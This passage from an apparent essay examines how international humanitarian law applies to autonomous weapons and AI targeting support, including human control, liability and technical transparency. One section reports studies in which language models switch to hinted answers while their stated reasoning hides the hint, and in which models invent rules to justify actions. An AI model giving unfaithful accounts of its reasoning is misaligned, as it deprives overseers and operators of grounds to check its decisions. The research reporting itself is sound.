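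He also sees ways in which machines could improve compliance. They don't get tired or seek revenge, they can circle for longer to gather information, and an army can risk losing a machine where it would not ask a soldier to die. On the duty to call off an attack, he notes that some weapons, such as shells and catapult stones, have never allowed it after launch. But even though he opposes new rules, he holds that an autonomous weapon must be able to cancel its attack, whether because of outside information or what its own sensors detect.

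Jensen's weakest argument is his appeal to disagreement among states. Their views do differ too widely for anyone to cite an agreed prohibition, but their disagreement doesn't settle what Article 57 means. His conclusion also depends on machines that don't yet exist, since he accepts for the sake of argument that current technology can't exercise human-like judgement.

### Control spread across many people

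Some lawyers and governments argue that human control doesn't depend only on the person who fires the weapon. Merel Ekelhof, whose example Jensen uses, describes an F-16 pilot who attacks an enemy position in bad weather. A targeting cell that includes a lawyer has reviewed the target. The pilot can't see it properly and relies on the aircraft's computer to suggest when to release the weapon, and on the weapon's guidance to hit the right place. The pilot doesn't gather intelligence or carry out a legal analysis. Attacks like this are routine, and Ekelhof concludes that control in armed forces is distributed. The British government argued similarly in 2019 that human control comes from the cumulative effect of safeguards across a weapon's development and use.

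In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) distinguish direct from indirect control and find both in American policy. Direct control concerns how far a system depends on a person, for instance whether an operator can override it. Indirect control is the trust people can have in a system's performance because others have designed, tested and reviewed it properly.

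The law gives the middle view some support. Article 36 binds the state at the design stage, and Article 57 applies to those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. The F-16 example gives weaker support, because the targeting cell had examined the position that the pilot bombed. When a weapon finds its own target, it is possible that nobody has examined the position. Engineers can make the weapon recognise a type of radar reliably, but they can't know years in advance who will be standing next to one. Distributed control can satisfy the law only if the people involved have, between them, made every judgement that the strike requires.

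### A munition that hunts for radars

Suppose a commander wants to open a route for bombers and plans to send a loitering munition to search an area for up to three hours and destroy the first air-defence radar it finds. Staff know of ten radars there. Nine are in empty country, and the tenth is beside an apartment block, where a strike would probably kill 30 people. The munition recognises radar signals but can't detect people.

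Distinction is fairly easy here, provided that no civilian radar sends out a similar signal. Military radars are military objectives by nature, so a radar that is a lawful target at launch will usually still be lawful to attack three hours later. Proportionality is harder. If the munition is equally likely to find any of the ten, the expected number of deaths is 30 divided by 10, or three. A commander who treats the whole flight as one attack might find three deaths acceptable for destroying a radar.

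The ICRC would not allow this. It treats each strike on a target the weapon selects as a separate attack, which begins when a person activates the weapon, and it requires every possible strike to be lawful. The commander may count a radar's importance to the whole air-defence system, but has to weigh it against 30 deaths. Unless destroying the radar would justify those deaths, the commander must keep the munition away from the apartment block. The commander should also end the search once the bombers have passed, because destroying a radar would then bring less military advantage, while just as many people would be in the block.

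Jensen's approach leads to much the same conclusion for this munition, although his article doesn't settle whether a commander may average the harm. The weapon can't account for lives it can't detect, so people must weigh those lives before launch or not launch it.

Suppose the weapon also has a camera that detects people, and the commander instructs it to abort if anyone is within 200 metres of the radar. The commander has then made the moral judgement, and the machine only takes a measurement. Jensen would accept this if it worked. The ICRC probably could too, as long as the commander didn't rely on the camera alone and took the other feasible precautions.

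The two sides disagree about a third version, in which the software decides how many deaths would be justified at that moment to destroy a particular radar. Jensen would consider this lawful if a rigorous review showed that the software applied the rule well enough, but the ICRC would consider it unlawful however good the results, because no person would have made the assessment. The legal dispute is therefore narrower than it appears from the political argument about autonomous weapons, at least for weapons aimed at military equipment.

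On the middle view, engineers, reviewers, intelligence staff and the commander can together account for strikes on ten fixed radars. If an eleventh radar is mobile and parks beside a school after launch, none of them has judged whether to strike it there. This was foreseeable, so the commander should have kept the munition out of the town or kept a communications link to it. The ICRC holds that the rules on precautions may require the commander to use a different weapon if it would let a person intervene.

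### Human rights law and policing

Outside the conduct of hostilities, human rights law governs the use of force, and it leaves far less room for autonomous weapons. A soldier may attack someone for belonging to the enemy's forces, but a police officer needs a reason to use force against a particular person at that moment. Brehm concludes that human rights law leaves an "extremely limited" scope for autonomous force, and that outside hostilities a person must be personally and actively engaged in every use of it. These limits also matter in wartime, because soldiers who run a checkpoint or guard a camp may be doing police work. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that if states develop autonomous weapons for use against people, the weapons may also be used in law enforcement. That would probably be incompatible with the rule that force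 must be absolutely necessary and a last resort.

### Restating, clarifying or creating a duty

A treaty's effect on the law would depend on what it required and on whose reading of the existing rules is right. Under the two main readings, four possible provisions would have these effects:

| Provision | ICRC's reading | Jensen's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers must verify targets and avoid excessive harm | Restates a duty | Restates a duty |
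| A person must assess all possible strikes before activation | Clarifies a duty | Creates a duty |
| Nobody may use autonomous weapons against people | Goes beyond existing law | Creates a duty |
| A person must approve each target | Creates a duty | Creates a duty |

Governments that think existing law suffices have a reasonable argument for the provision in the first row. Britain said in 2019 that nobody had produced clear evidence that the law was inadequate, and that using weapons that could not meet its standards would remain illegal. This is true, but each state decides for itself whether a weapon meets those standards. Two conscientious reviewers could agree on everything the third version of the radar munition does and still disagree about whether it is lawful. Jensen himself acknowledges that states have not always strictly observed the duty to review.

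The ICRC says that its recommended limits are grounded in existing law and that rigorous reviews should already impose many of them. It still wants a treaty because, it argues, states disagree about what the existing rules imply, and a common text would bring certainty. It also argues that some of the dangers need limits that those rules don't contain.

In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to add two such limits to the Geneva draft so that it would not "merely restate" the law. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and the other would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. A bus may be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning, but a weapon that recognises the bus could strike it in the afternoon, when it is carrying civilians again.

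Asking for a new rule is legally risky because governments may take it as an admission that existing law doesn't require a human decision. A state that didn't join the new treaty could then claim it has no such duty. The ICRC tries to prevent this by saying that the new limits would add to existing law without replacing it. A treaty could usefully say the same, because the states with the most advanced weapons may be the least likely to join.

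## How much an operator must understand

To apply either reading of the law, the commander who sent a munition to hunt for radars had to know what it could detect and how long it would search, but not how its software worked. "Understanding" a system can mean several things, and on a fair reading of existing law, the people involved need different kinds of it:

| What there is to understand | Operator | Commander | Reviewer |
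|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits: what the system is for and when it fails | Yes | Yes | Yes, and has to find the limits |
| Reliability in the present setting | Enough to notice when conditions change | Yes, but the law sets no threshold | Yes, for the settings in which forces expect to use it |
| Reasons for a particular output | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, according to the ICRC |
| Internal workings | No | No | Only as far as predicting behaviour requires |

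### What users have to know

In November 2022 SIPRI asked 27 legal experts at a workshop what the user of an autonomous weapon, whether operator or commander, must understand about it. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac 2023) reports that participants thought the user should know what kinds of people or objects the weapon could strike in its area and period of operation, what makes it strike or hold back, what in the surroundings could affect it, and how and when a person can intervene. They thought the user should also know the facts that bear on the lawfulness of the attack, and the risk that the weapon malfunctions or picks the wrong target.

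Most of what an operator must understand is the weapon's purpose and limits. Delegations to the Geneva expert group similarly said in 2018 that operators would have to know the weapon's characteristics, be assured that these suit the environment, and have enough reliable information to make conscious decisions (quoted in Devitt, *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2021). Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) suggests starting with the target profile, the set of conditions under which a weapon will apply force. Every weapon that finds its own targets has one. A commander who knows that a weapon is set to detect a particular radar signal can ask what else in the area gives off a similar one.

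The standard for reliability is harder to define, because IHL sets no maximum failure rate. Some governments say that users must be "reasonably certain" of a weapon's effects. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Additional Protocol is stricter, at least for identifying targets, and tells commanders to seek more information if they have even slight doubt. Participants in the SIPRI workshop also disagreed about whether users must foresee when and where the weapon will strike, or only the type of target and the area. The United States, which takes the more permissive view, has argued that a commander may use a weapon to attack specific targets that the commander didn't know of when activating it.

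On either view, somebody has to judge how well the weapon will perform in a particular place against a particular enemy. Reviewers can't do that years in advance, and commanders can't run trials during a battle. In the Lieber Institute's *Lawfully Using Autonomous Weapon Technologies* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, proposes a way to divide the work. Programmers, reviewers and commanders would agree on an intended operational environment, such as towns and suburbs of low to medium density, in daytime and normal weather, against regular forces. Within that environment, commanders could rely on the reviewers' legal assessment. The state would supply the accuracy figures and the training, and the commander would decide whether each operation fits the agreed environment. An operator supervising the weapon would need to notice if the operation stopped fitting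 it.

This seems the right division of labour, though it works only if the commander can recognise the boundary. "Regular forces" may describe an enemy in the first month of a war but not in the sixth, if its soldiers have stopped wearing uniforms. The people who write these boundaries may also struggle. Kwik (2026) points out in *Risks to IHL Compliance* that many of those involved lack legal expertise and that abstract rules are difficult to turn into concrete specifications.

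Hardly anyone thinks that users must know how a system works internally. Several of the workshop's participants said that requiring deep technical knowledge would be neither legally nor practically feasible. Even the designers of a large neural network lack such knowledge, so a law that required it would in effect ban most modern machine learning in weapons.

### The case against fully opaque systems

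Kwik and van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, ask whether a state can obey IHL with a weapon that nobody can interpret. They explain that armed forces have reason to build one because the tasks they most want to automate, such as telling fighters from civilians in a crowded city, are the ones programmers find hardest to specify. Machine learning can handle some of these tasks, but the resulting systems are opaque, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but can't follow how the system connects them. Opacity comes in degrees, and with some systems people can at least roughly rank the factors that mattered. The article covers armed robots, not software that only advises a commander.

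Opacity causes problems as early as development, because a state has to know how reliably a weapon distinguishes civilian from military targets before fielding it. For a conventional weapon, engineers can measure accuracy and spread. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal, for example, regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because its users couldn't direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. Tests of an opaque system support weaker conclusions, since real conditions may differ from the training data and nobody can list every scenario in which the system might fail. Kwik and van Engers compare interpretability to an exam that makes students explain their answers, because it lets designers see whether the algorithm has learned the right thing or misinterprets the situation. They accept that the law doesn't require perfection, and urge governments to consider what numerical standard of reliability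 would be acceptable.

When deploying a weapon, commanders have to forecast the harm an attack will do. They have some sense of how wind, visibility and distance affect a shell, but not of how an algorithm will react to more bystanders or to an enemy's countermeasures. Kwik and van Engers say a commander needs a reasonable understanding of what the weapon will do in the situation at hand, and that knowing how inputs affect its behaviour would probably be enough. They don't ask for explanations at this stage, because nobody can audit an algorithm when lives are at stake. The commander's knowledge has to come from the people who tested the system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence systems shot down two friendly aircraft, partly because developers hadn't looked hard enough for the system's weaknesses, so its operators didn't know about them.

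After a wrongful strike, states have a duty to prevent it from happening again and, for the gravest breaches, to prosecute. Investigators may have little evidence if the weapon destroyed itself on impact and its workings were opaque. They need to know whether an enemy's trick or a design fault caused the error, because the same software may be running in other weapons. Opacity also makes it harder to decide who is to blame.

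Kwik and van Engers conclude that IHL contains no explicit ban on opaque AI, but that a fully opaque weapon makes many legal duties "difficult if not impossible to fulfil". One could therefore argue that no state can lawfully use such a weapon. They want states to build in interpretability from the start, even if this somewhat reduces performance, for instance by freezing an algorithm after development so that it stops learning in the field.

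Kwik and van Engers' own analysis supports a narrower conclusion. During deployment, the commander needs to be able to foresee the weapon's behaviour. Explanations are one way to achieve that, and thorough testing in similar conditions is another. After an error, Kwik and van Engers allow a user who can't fix the cause to withdraw the weapon instead. So a state could lawfully use an opaque weapon if it tested the weapon well, used it only in the tested conditions and withdrew it after any error that the state couldn't explain. Those limits would be very inconvenient in wartime, and a state that kept using the weapon after an unexplained error would be hard to defend.

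Kwik and van Engers later refined the position in *Performance or Explainability?* (2023), which holds that IHL sets a minimum for both performance and explainability, and that performance takes priority once a weapon meets both. The Asser Institute's *Performance or explainability?* (2024) explains that the two trade off because simpler algorithms are easier to follow but tend to predict less well. A state that insists on too much explanation may therefore get a weapon that makes more mistakes.

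### Soldiers and missiles

Soldiers fire missiles without knowing how the guidance works, and nobody considers this unlawful. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2025) argues that autonomous weapons need no stricter standard. Once launched, they only execute a process, as a shell follows its trajectory, so any breach of the law must come from the choices of the person who used them. That person needs a weapon that is "predictable enough for a particular mission".

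Wood relies on the Rendulic rule, which comes from a war crimes trial after the Second World War. Under this rule, courts judge commanders by the information reasonably available to them at the time. An infantryman clearing a trench should notice that a wounded enemy can no longer fight, while a pilot strafing the trench may be unable to tell. By the same reasoning, the legal duties of an autonomous weapon's user depend partly on the weapon's sensors and its distance from the fighting.

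In Wood's main example, an enemy command centre in a city contains soldiers and five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries. He assumes that destroying it would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers but only three to five of the civilians. Those civilians would die because the drone's software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the law would require the attacker to use the drone.

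The commander in this story doesn't know why the software confuses mops with rifles, and it is unclear how an explanation would help. But they know which objects it confuses and roughly how many people will die as a result. Wood's standard therefore requires considerable knowledge of the software's limits and reliability. A commander who had no idea whether the drone would kill three civilians or ten couldn't make the comparison on which Wood's conclusion depends.

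The ICRC would probably reject the conclusion because it treats each strike as a separate attack, which would make the drone's shot at a cleaner an attack on a civilian. Wood counts only one attack, the commander's attack on the building.

The comparison with missiles also leaves out a difference in how the two kinds of weapon fail. A missile that misses usually lands near its aim point, while an autonomous weapon that misidentifies its target can kill the wrong person anywhere in its search area. Bruun and colleagues note that debates about whether the effects of explosive weapons are foreseeable tend to concern knock-on effects, whereas with autonomous weapons they concern what the weapon hits. Kwik adds that experience doesn't help. A seasoned commander can tell when a rocket launcher would endanger civilians, but can't learn from any amount of practice why a reflection from a stained-glass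 window makes a reliable weapon malfunction.

Wood's argument therefore works when someone has already recorded the weapon's mistakes in similar conditions. It is less helpful in new conditions, where an explanation might be the only warning that the system depends on something missing there.

It also doesn't carry over to decision-support systems. A soldier who doesn't know how a missile flies still knows why they are firing it. When software proposes the target, the soldier may not understand the reason for the attack.

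### What a flag is worth

Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, argues for explainability in *Targeting in the Black Box* (Lieber Institute, 2024). Commanders have to verify targets, and he thinks this is difficult if they don't know what information led the software to a target or how it weighed that information. He makes a similar argument about distinction, which requires an honest judgement based on the relevant facts. On proportionality, he argues that a commander who can't see how the software weighed lives against military advantage has lost control of the assessment.

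The argument about proportionality is strong if the software does the weighing. The argument about verification is weaker, because a commander can verify a target without knowing why the software recommended it. If a drone's camera shows soldiers loading rockets into a warehouse, it no longer matters why the software suggested the warehouse. The commander needs good reasons for the attack, but these may differ from the factors that produced the recommendation. Sullivan is right when the recommendation is most or all of the evidence.

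Philosophers distinguish a belief that happens to be true from one that is justified. Devitt gives the example of a soldier who takes someone for a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is helping them. The soldier may be right, but only by luck, since the charity helps fighters too. An officer who accepts a target because software flagged it is in much the same position, unless the officer knows how often the software is right.

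An illustration with invented figures shows how far off a guess can be. Suppose that software screens 100,000 people, of whom 1 per cent are fighters. It flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Others | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flagged people, about 15 per cent, are fighters. The software's error rate is low within each group, but non-fighters outnumber fighters 99 to 1, so it wrongly flags far more non-fighters than it correctly flags fighters.

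Suppose also that the manufacturer tells the operator that the software is "95 per cent accurate". This is true, because it classifies 94,950 of the 100,000 people correctly, but software that flagged nobody would be 99 per cent accurate. An operator who is told only the manufacturer's figure will probably assume that a flagged person is almost certainly a fighter, when the chance is less than one in six.

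The chance that a flagged person is a fighter also depends on the setting. If most civilians have fled a town and 30 per cent of the people left are fighters, the same software, with unchanged error rates, is correct for 89 per cent of the people it flags. Its overall accuracy falls slightly, to 93.5 per cent. In a district where only 0.5 per cent of people are fighters, 8 per cent of those it flags are fighters. To interpret a flag, an operator therefore has to know the two error rates and the share of fighters in the population. In war that share is usually a guess, and basing it on the software's own flags would make the guess worse.

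The Additional Protocol requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt. A flag that is wrong 85 per cent of the time leaves so much doubt that it can justify a closer look but not an attack. Suppose a second source, with the same error rates, checks everyone whom the software flagged. If its mistakes are independent of the software's, it will confirm 810 fighters and about 248 others, so 23 per cent of the people on the shorter list will still not be fighters. If both rely on the same phone records, the second source may repeat the software's mistakes and add very little.

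An operator can learn all this without an explanation of the software's internal workings. Kwik says that commanders planning an attack have no time to scrutinise half a dozen accuracy metrics. They could read one sentence, such as "About 15 of every 100 people the software flags here are fighters." The state has to supply this figure, because an operator can't work it out from the screen. Knowing why the software flagged each person would then help to separate the 900 fighters from the 4,950 others. If it flagged a man because he often visits a fighter's house, for example, an analyst could find out whether he is the family's doctor.

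### When nobody could foresee the error

A commander can break the rules on attacks without committing a crime, because criminal liability requires the commander to have known more. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, describes a growing divide between the law as armed forces apply it during combat and as courts apply it afterwards, in prosecutions and claims for reparation.

Under Article 30 of the 1998 Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different standard. They must have meant to cause the result, or known that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The proportionality rule, by contrast, depends on the harm that "may be expected". To convict someone of the corresponding war crime, prosecutors must show that the attacker knew the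 attack would cause clearly excessive harm. A commander who ignored an obvious warning might therefore break that rule without committing the crime.

Lawyers disagree about whether commanders are guilty if they know that a weapon might kill civilians unlawfully and use it anyway. Many legal systems treat people as guilty if they knew of the risk and accepted it, a standard called *dolus eventualis*, which is close to recklessness. ICC judges adopted this standard in 2007, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. Another chamber rejected it two years later in Jean-Pierre Bemba's case, and the court has since leaned the same way. The Yugoslav tribunal, which had its own statute, held in 2003 that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A decision to launch a poorly understood weapon could therefore be a crime in one court but not in another.

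Even the lower standard doesn't cover someone who was unaware of any risk. Kwik and van Engers argue that opacity could shield users and designers by keeping them ignorant. In a 2017 American case they cite, an appeals court found that a trader named Coscia had intended to manipulate a market with an algorithm that placed false orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for such an algorithm. If he had only asked it to maximise profit, and it had learned to place false orders by itself, a conviction would have been much less likely.

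Causation raises similar difficulties. If wind carries a missile into an apartment block, courts still treat the person who launched it as the cause, as long as a reasonable person could have foreseen the result. With an opaque weapon, nobody may know what caused the mistake. For example, an enemy soldier who disguises himself to escape the software might unwittingly lead it to misclassify a civilian.

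Critics of autonomous weapons use the term "accountability gap" for cases where someone is killed unlawfully but no one is guilty. Commanders can be guilty of crimes they should have known their subordinates were committing, which is a lower standard than Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets. But a machine can't commit a crime, so its commander can't be held responsible in this way.

Part of the supposed gap in responsibility also exists with ordinary weapons. If a well-maintained missile malfunctions and kills a family, no one is guilty, and most lawyers don't think anyone should be. According to Bruun and colleagues, states and experts seem to agree that an incident does not violate IHL if nobody intended or foresaw the error and the attacking side had taken reasonable care. The worry about opaque weapons must therefore be that such incidents will be common, or that armed forces will use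 them as an excuse.

An individual error may be unforeseeable even when the error rate is foreseeable. Suppose an officer orders attacks on all 5,850 flagged people, knowing that only about 15 per cent are fighters. The officer can't tell which people the software has misidentified, but knows that many civilians will die. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the officer meant to make civilians the object of the attack, but showing that no one could predict the individual errors would hardly help the defence.

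An officer who had heard only that the software was 95 per cent accurate might sincerely believe that nearly everyone on the list was a fighter, and would probably escape conviction. Whoever held back the other figures didn't order the attack, and prosecutors would have to show what that person knew about how the officer would use the list. The state would still be responsible for any breach of IHL, because state responsibility generally doesn't require proof of any individual's criminal intent.

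## What technical transparency can show

An officer who knows only that software is "95 per cent accurate" lacks figures that its makers could have supplied. Engineers can also provide a model simple enough to read, an explanation of a particular output, a confidence score for each target, a test report, and a log of what the software and its users did. These tools suit different people, and better engineering would not fix all of their failures.

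### Models that people can read

An inherently interpretable model is one whose calculation a person can follow. The simplest kind is a scoring system, which adds up points. Suppose software that looks for rocket launchers gives a vehicle four points for a launch rail and three if radar detected a rocket leaving the area in the last ten minutes, and flags any vehicle with at least six points. An operator can see at once that a flagged vehicle would have only four points without the radar report, and can ask how reliable the report is. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) classes scoring systems as additive models, a larger family in which a feature's contribution can follow a curve instead of being a fixed number of points.

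According to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the advantage of such models is that the explanation is the model's actual logic, whereas methods that explain a complex model afterwards only approximate it. But the explanation covers only the calculation, not the accuracy of the inputs. A readable model given the Minab school's listing as a Revolutionary Guard facility would have produced a wrong result with a clear explanation.

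Readable models also need inputs that people can understand. If a model added points for each of a million pixels, the arithmetic would be simple, but nobody could follow it. A separate system therefore has to recognise the launch rail in the video first, and that system is usually an opaque neural network.

### Explaining an opaque model from outside

Other methods are used to explain an opaque model's output in a single case. Surrogate methods such as LIME run the model on many slightly altered versions of the case and fit a simple model to the results. Feature-attribution methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients give each input a number for its contribution to the output. For an image, these numbers can be shown as a map of bright and dark areas.

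A surrogate may be wrong about anything far from the original case. Attributions can mislead in a less obvious way. In SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the inputs' contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for some reference cases. Suppose a model scores a man by how often he has visited a certain house, giving 0.2 for no visits, 0.2 for three and 0.9 for four. If the reference case is no visits, a man's three visits contribute 0.2 minus 0.2, or zero. An analyst might conclude that the visits don't matter, but one more would raise his score to 0.9.

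*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. For reasonably complex models, someone who relies on such methods can't be sure of predicting better than chance how the output would change if an input changed. This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model many times. An analyst could remove one phone record, see whether the software still flags the man, then repeat this for each record. This works well for a specific question if the altered cases are realistic.

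Explanation software can also have ordinary bugs. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports that, during development, the obvious way of reading LIME's output reversed every explanation. An automatic test on a model whose behaviour is already known now guards against this error. An operator looking at a single explanation would have no such check.

### The stated reasoning of language models

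Language models can give reasons in fluent prose, which makes them attractive for military work. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) proposes using them to support decisions while people keep control. In late 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that they were bringing Anthropic's Claude models to American intelligence and defence operations (Wei and Shu, *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, 2026).

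Many such models write out intermediate steps before answering, a technique called chain of thought. These steps are output from the same network as the answer, and they are not guaranteed to describe what the network computed, even though they look like a record of it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate.

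In one example, researchers traced the internals of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found that it combined a kind of lookup table for numbers of about that size with a separate calculation. When they asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. The answer was right and the explanation was plausible, so a reader would have no reason to doubt that the model had used this method.

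Barez and colleagues suggest that this mismatch comes partly from the architecture of language models. A model processes information along many routes at once, but text can only present one step at a time. Some routes are redundant, so researchers can delete a step from the written reasoning and still get the same answer.

Researchers measure the problem by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Another language model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models.

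Only 35.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint when it was a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, compared with 53.9 per cent when the hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor. In a military headquarters, a similar hint would be a note in the prompt that a senior officer believes a building is a command post. A model might agree because of the note but cite only antennas and vehicle movements in its reasoning.

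These percentages are rough. A second method of classifying the same cases gave 82.6 per cent overall. For the model DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8 per cent where an earlier study had found 39 per cent, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. In a cruder keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, which are what a user normally sees. An officer who sees only the answer therefore gets much less information than the system has produced.

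*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence on the other side. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in similar cases. They showed other models a question and one model's answer, then had them predict that model's answer to a slightly different question, with and without its explanation of the first answer. They measured the gain as the share of prediction error that the explanation removed. For example, raising accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent removes 9 of the 30 points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. Across 18 models, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped more than those that other models wrote for it, even when the other models were stronger.

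However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when it could have swerved into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. It swerved when the sexes were reversed. The tests used yes-or-no questions on topics such as heart disease and traffic accidents, so the rates may not apply to targeting. But explanations that are informative on average can still be a poor basis for approving a particular attack.

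A model's stated reasoning seems more reliable when the model needs it to solve the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence for this, and also that models often keep producing reasoning long after settling on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests the connection by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether the rest of the text follows them. A reviewer could run this test on targeting software, though an operator could not run it for every target.

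Ignoring the text altogether would be a mistake. If it mentions that a record is ten years old, someone should check the record, but the absence of any mentioned problem is weak evidence that there isn't one. Many developers rely on the text more heavily than this. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought, and 217 presented methods or safety arguments that depended on the reasoning being faithful. Among papers on autonomous systems, 14 of 37 did.

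A faithful explanation can also be wrong about the law. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tested language models on military doctrine, found that the models were better at spotting facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at applying proportionality. Some models invented rules when they had to justify an action. A legal adviser would probably catch an invented rule, but an operator with only five minutes might not.

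### Confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. Of all the targets the software marks at 90 per cent, nine in ten should be valid. To calibrate the scores, engineers compare them with cases whose true answers they know and adjust them until they match how often the software was right. The operator gets a single number that takes a second to read.

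Calibration is an average, so a score can be calibrated overall but inaccurate for particular kinds of target. Suppose software gives each of 500 vehicles and 500 houses a 90 per cent chance of being a military target, and 490 of the vehicles and 410 of the houses are. The score is perfectly calibrated across all 1,000, but the correct figure for the houses is 82 per cent. A calibrated score may also be useless. If 1 per cent of a population are fighters, software that gives every person a 1 per cent chance of being a fighter is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish fighters from anyone else.

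Moving a system to a new place causes more serious errors. In the earlier illustration, the screening software was used in a town where 30 per cent of people were fighters, and 89 per cent of the people it flagged were fighters. A display calibrated there would show "89 per cent" for each flagged person. It would show the same figure in a region where 1 per cent of people are fighters, although the true figure would be 15 per cent. Engineers can correct this if they know the new share of fighters, but in war they usually don't.

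Armed forces also struggle to collect the correct answers needed for calibration. Staff may never learn whether someone they killed was a fighter, and if they record every man killed as a fighter, a bad score will look well calibrated. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024) warns that biased data could lead software to treat all civilian men as combatants. She also says published success rates may be deceptive for systems that keep learning, because the rates change with the data.

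### What 300 clean trials establish

A test report lists what testers did and how often the system failed. Suppose an autonomous weapon goes through 300 independent trials, with civilian objects among the possible targets, and never attacks a wrong one. That sounds close to perfect. But if the true rate of wrongful engagements is *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

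(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so after *n* clean trials the bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean trials, the true rate may be far below 1 per cent, but the trials can't rule out a rate just under it. At that rate, about 100 of every 10,000 engagements would be wrongful. Testers would need about 3,000 clean trials to bring the bound down to 0.1 per cent. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

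The trials must also be independent. If testers run ten scenarios 30 times each, and the software always does the same thing in the same scenario, they have effectively run only ten trials, and the bound is 26 per cent. Results can also mislead if a supplier repeats a failed test until the weapon passes. A weapon with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials, so a supplier who started again after every failure would have about an even chance of passing within 14 attempts. A reviewer therefore needs to see the failed attempts as well as the successful one.

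### When the war differs from the test

The calculation assumes that trials resemble the engagements that follow. Suppose the weapon's true error rate is 0.1 per cent in open desert, where all 300 trials took place, and 10 per cent in towns. It has a 74 per cent chance of a clean test. If a fifth of its engagements in the war are in towns, its overall error rate will be:

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.08%

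That is twice the supposed upper bound, even though the testers' arithmetic was correct. Another 30,000 trials in the desert would make the desert estimate more precise but provide no information about towns.

A test that includes only a few trials in towns gives weak evidence of how the system performs there. If 300 trials were completed without a failure and 15 of them took place in towns, the upper bound on the failure rate in towns depends on those 15 alone and is about 18 per cent. A useful report therefore gives results separately for each type of terrain, weather, sensor and target. Many of these categories will contain few trials, so a supplier would prefer to publish only the total.

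A new sensor can have the same effect as new terrain. Software trained on images from one camera may receive slightly different images from a replacement, or from the same camera with dust on the lens. Testers can list such changes in advance, but an enemy's tricks are harder to list. If enemy soldiers discover that a tarpaulin makes the software misclassify their trucks as ambulances, a failure that was rare in testing could become common within a week.

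Viveros Álvarez gives a hypothetical example of software that reacts badly to something new. Fighters misuse one school bus or ambulance, and the system starts to treat every such vehicle as a legitimate target. She is right that developers can't design for every situation in a war, but testing is still useful as long as commanders keep to the conditions the tests covered.

### Logs

Wei and Shu propose that a military system log which model and version it used, the prompts, any rules that the case triggered, what people did in response, and the outcome. They haven't tested this design. It would be sensible to also log the evidence on the officer's screen, the age of each record, and the targets that officers rejected. Without the rejections, investigators could count the bad strikes but couldn't tell how often officers had caught similar mistakes.

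The version matters because suppliers update their models, and even a beneficial update may change the kinds of errors a model makes. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tested language models on military decisions, found that the choice of model was the main predictor of legal and moral risk in the strikes the models suggested. After an update, 300 clean trials of the old version may not show how the new one will behave. Wei and Shu want armed forces to be able to keep a fixed version and return to an earlier one.

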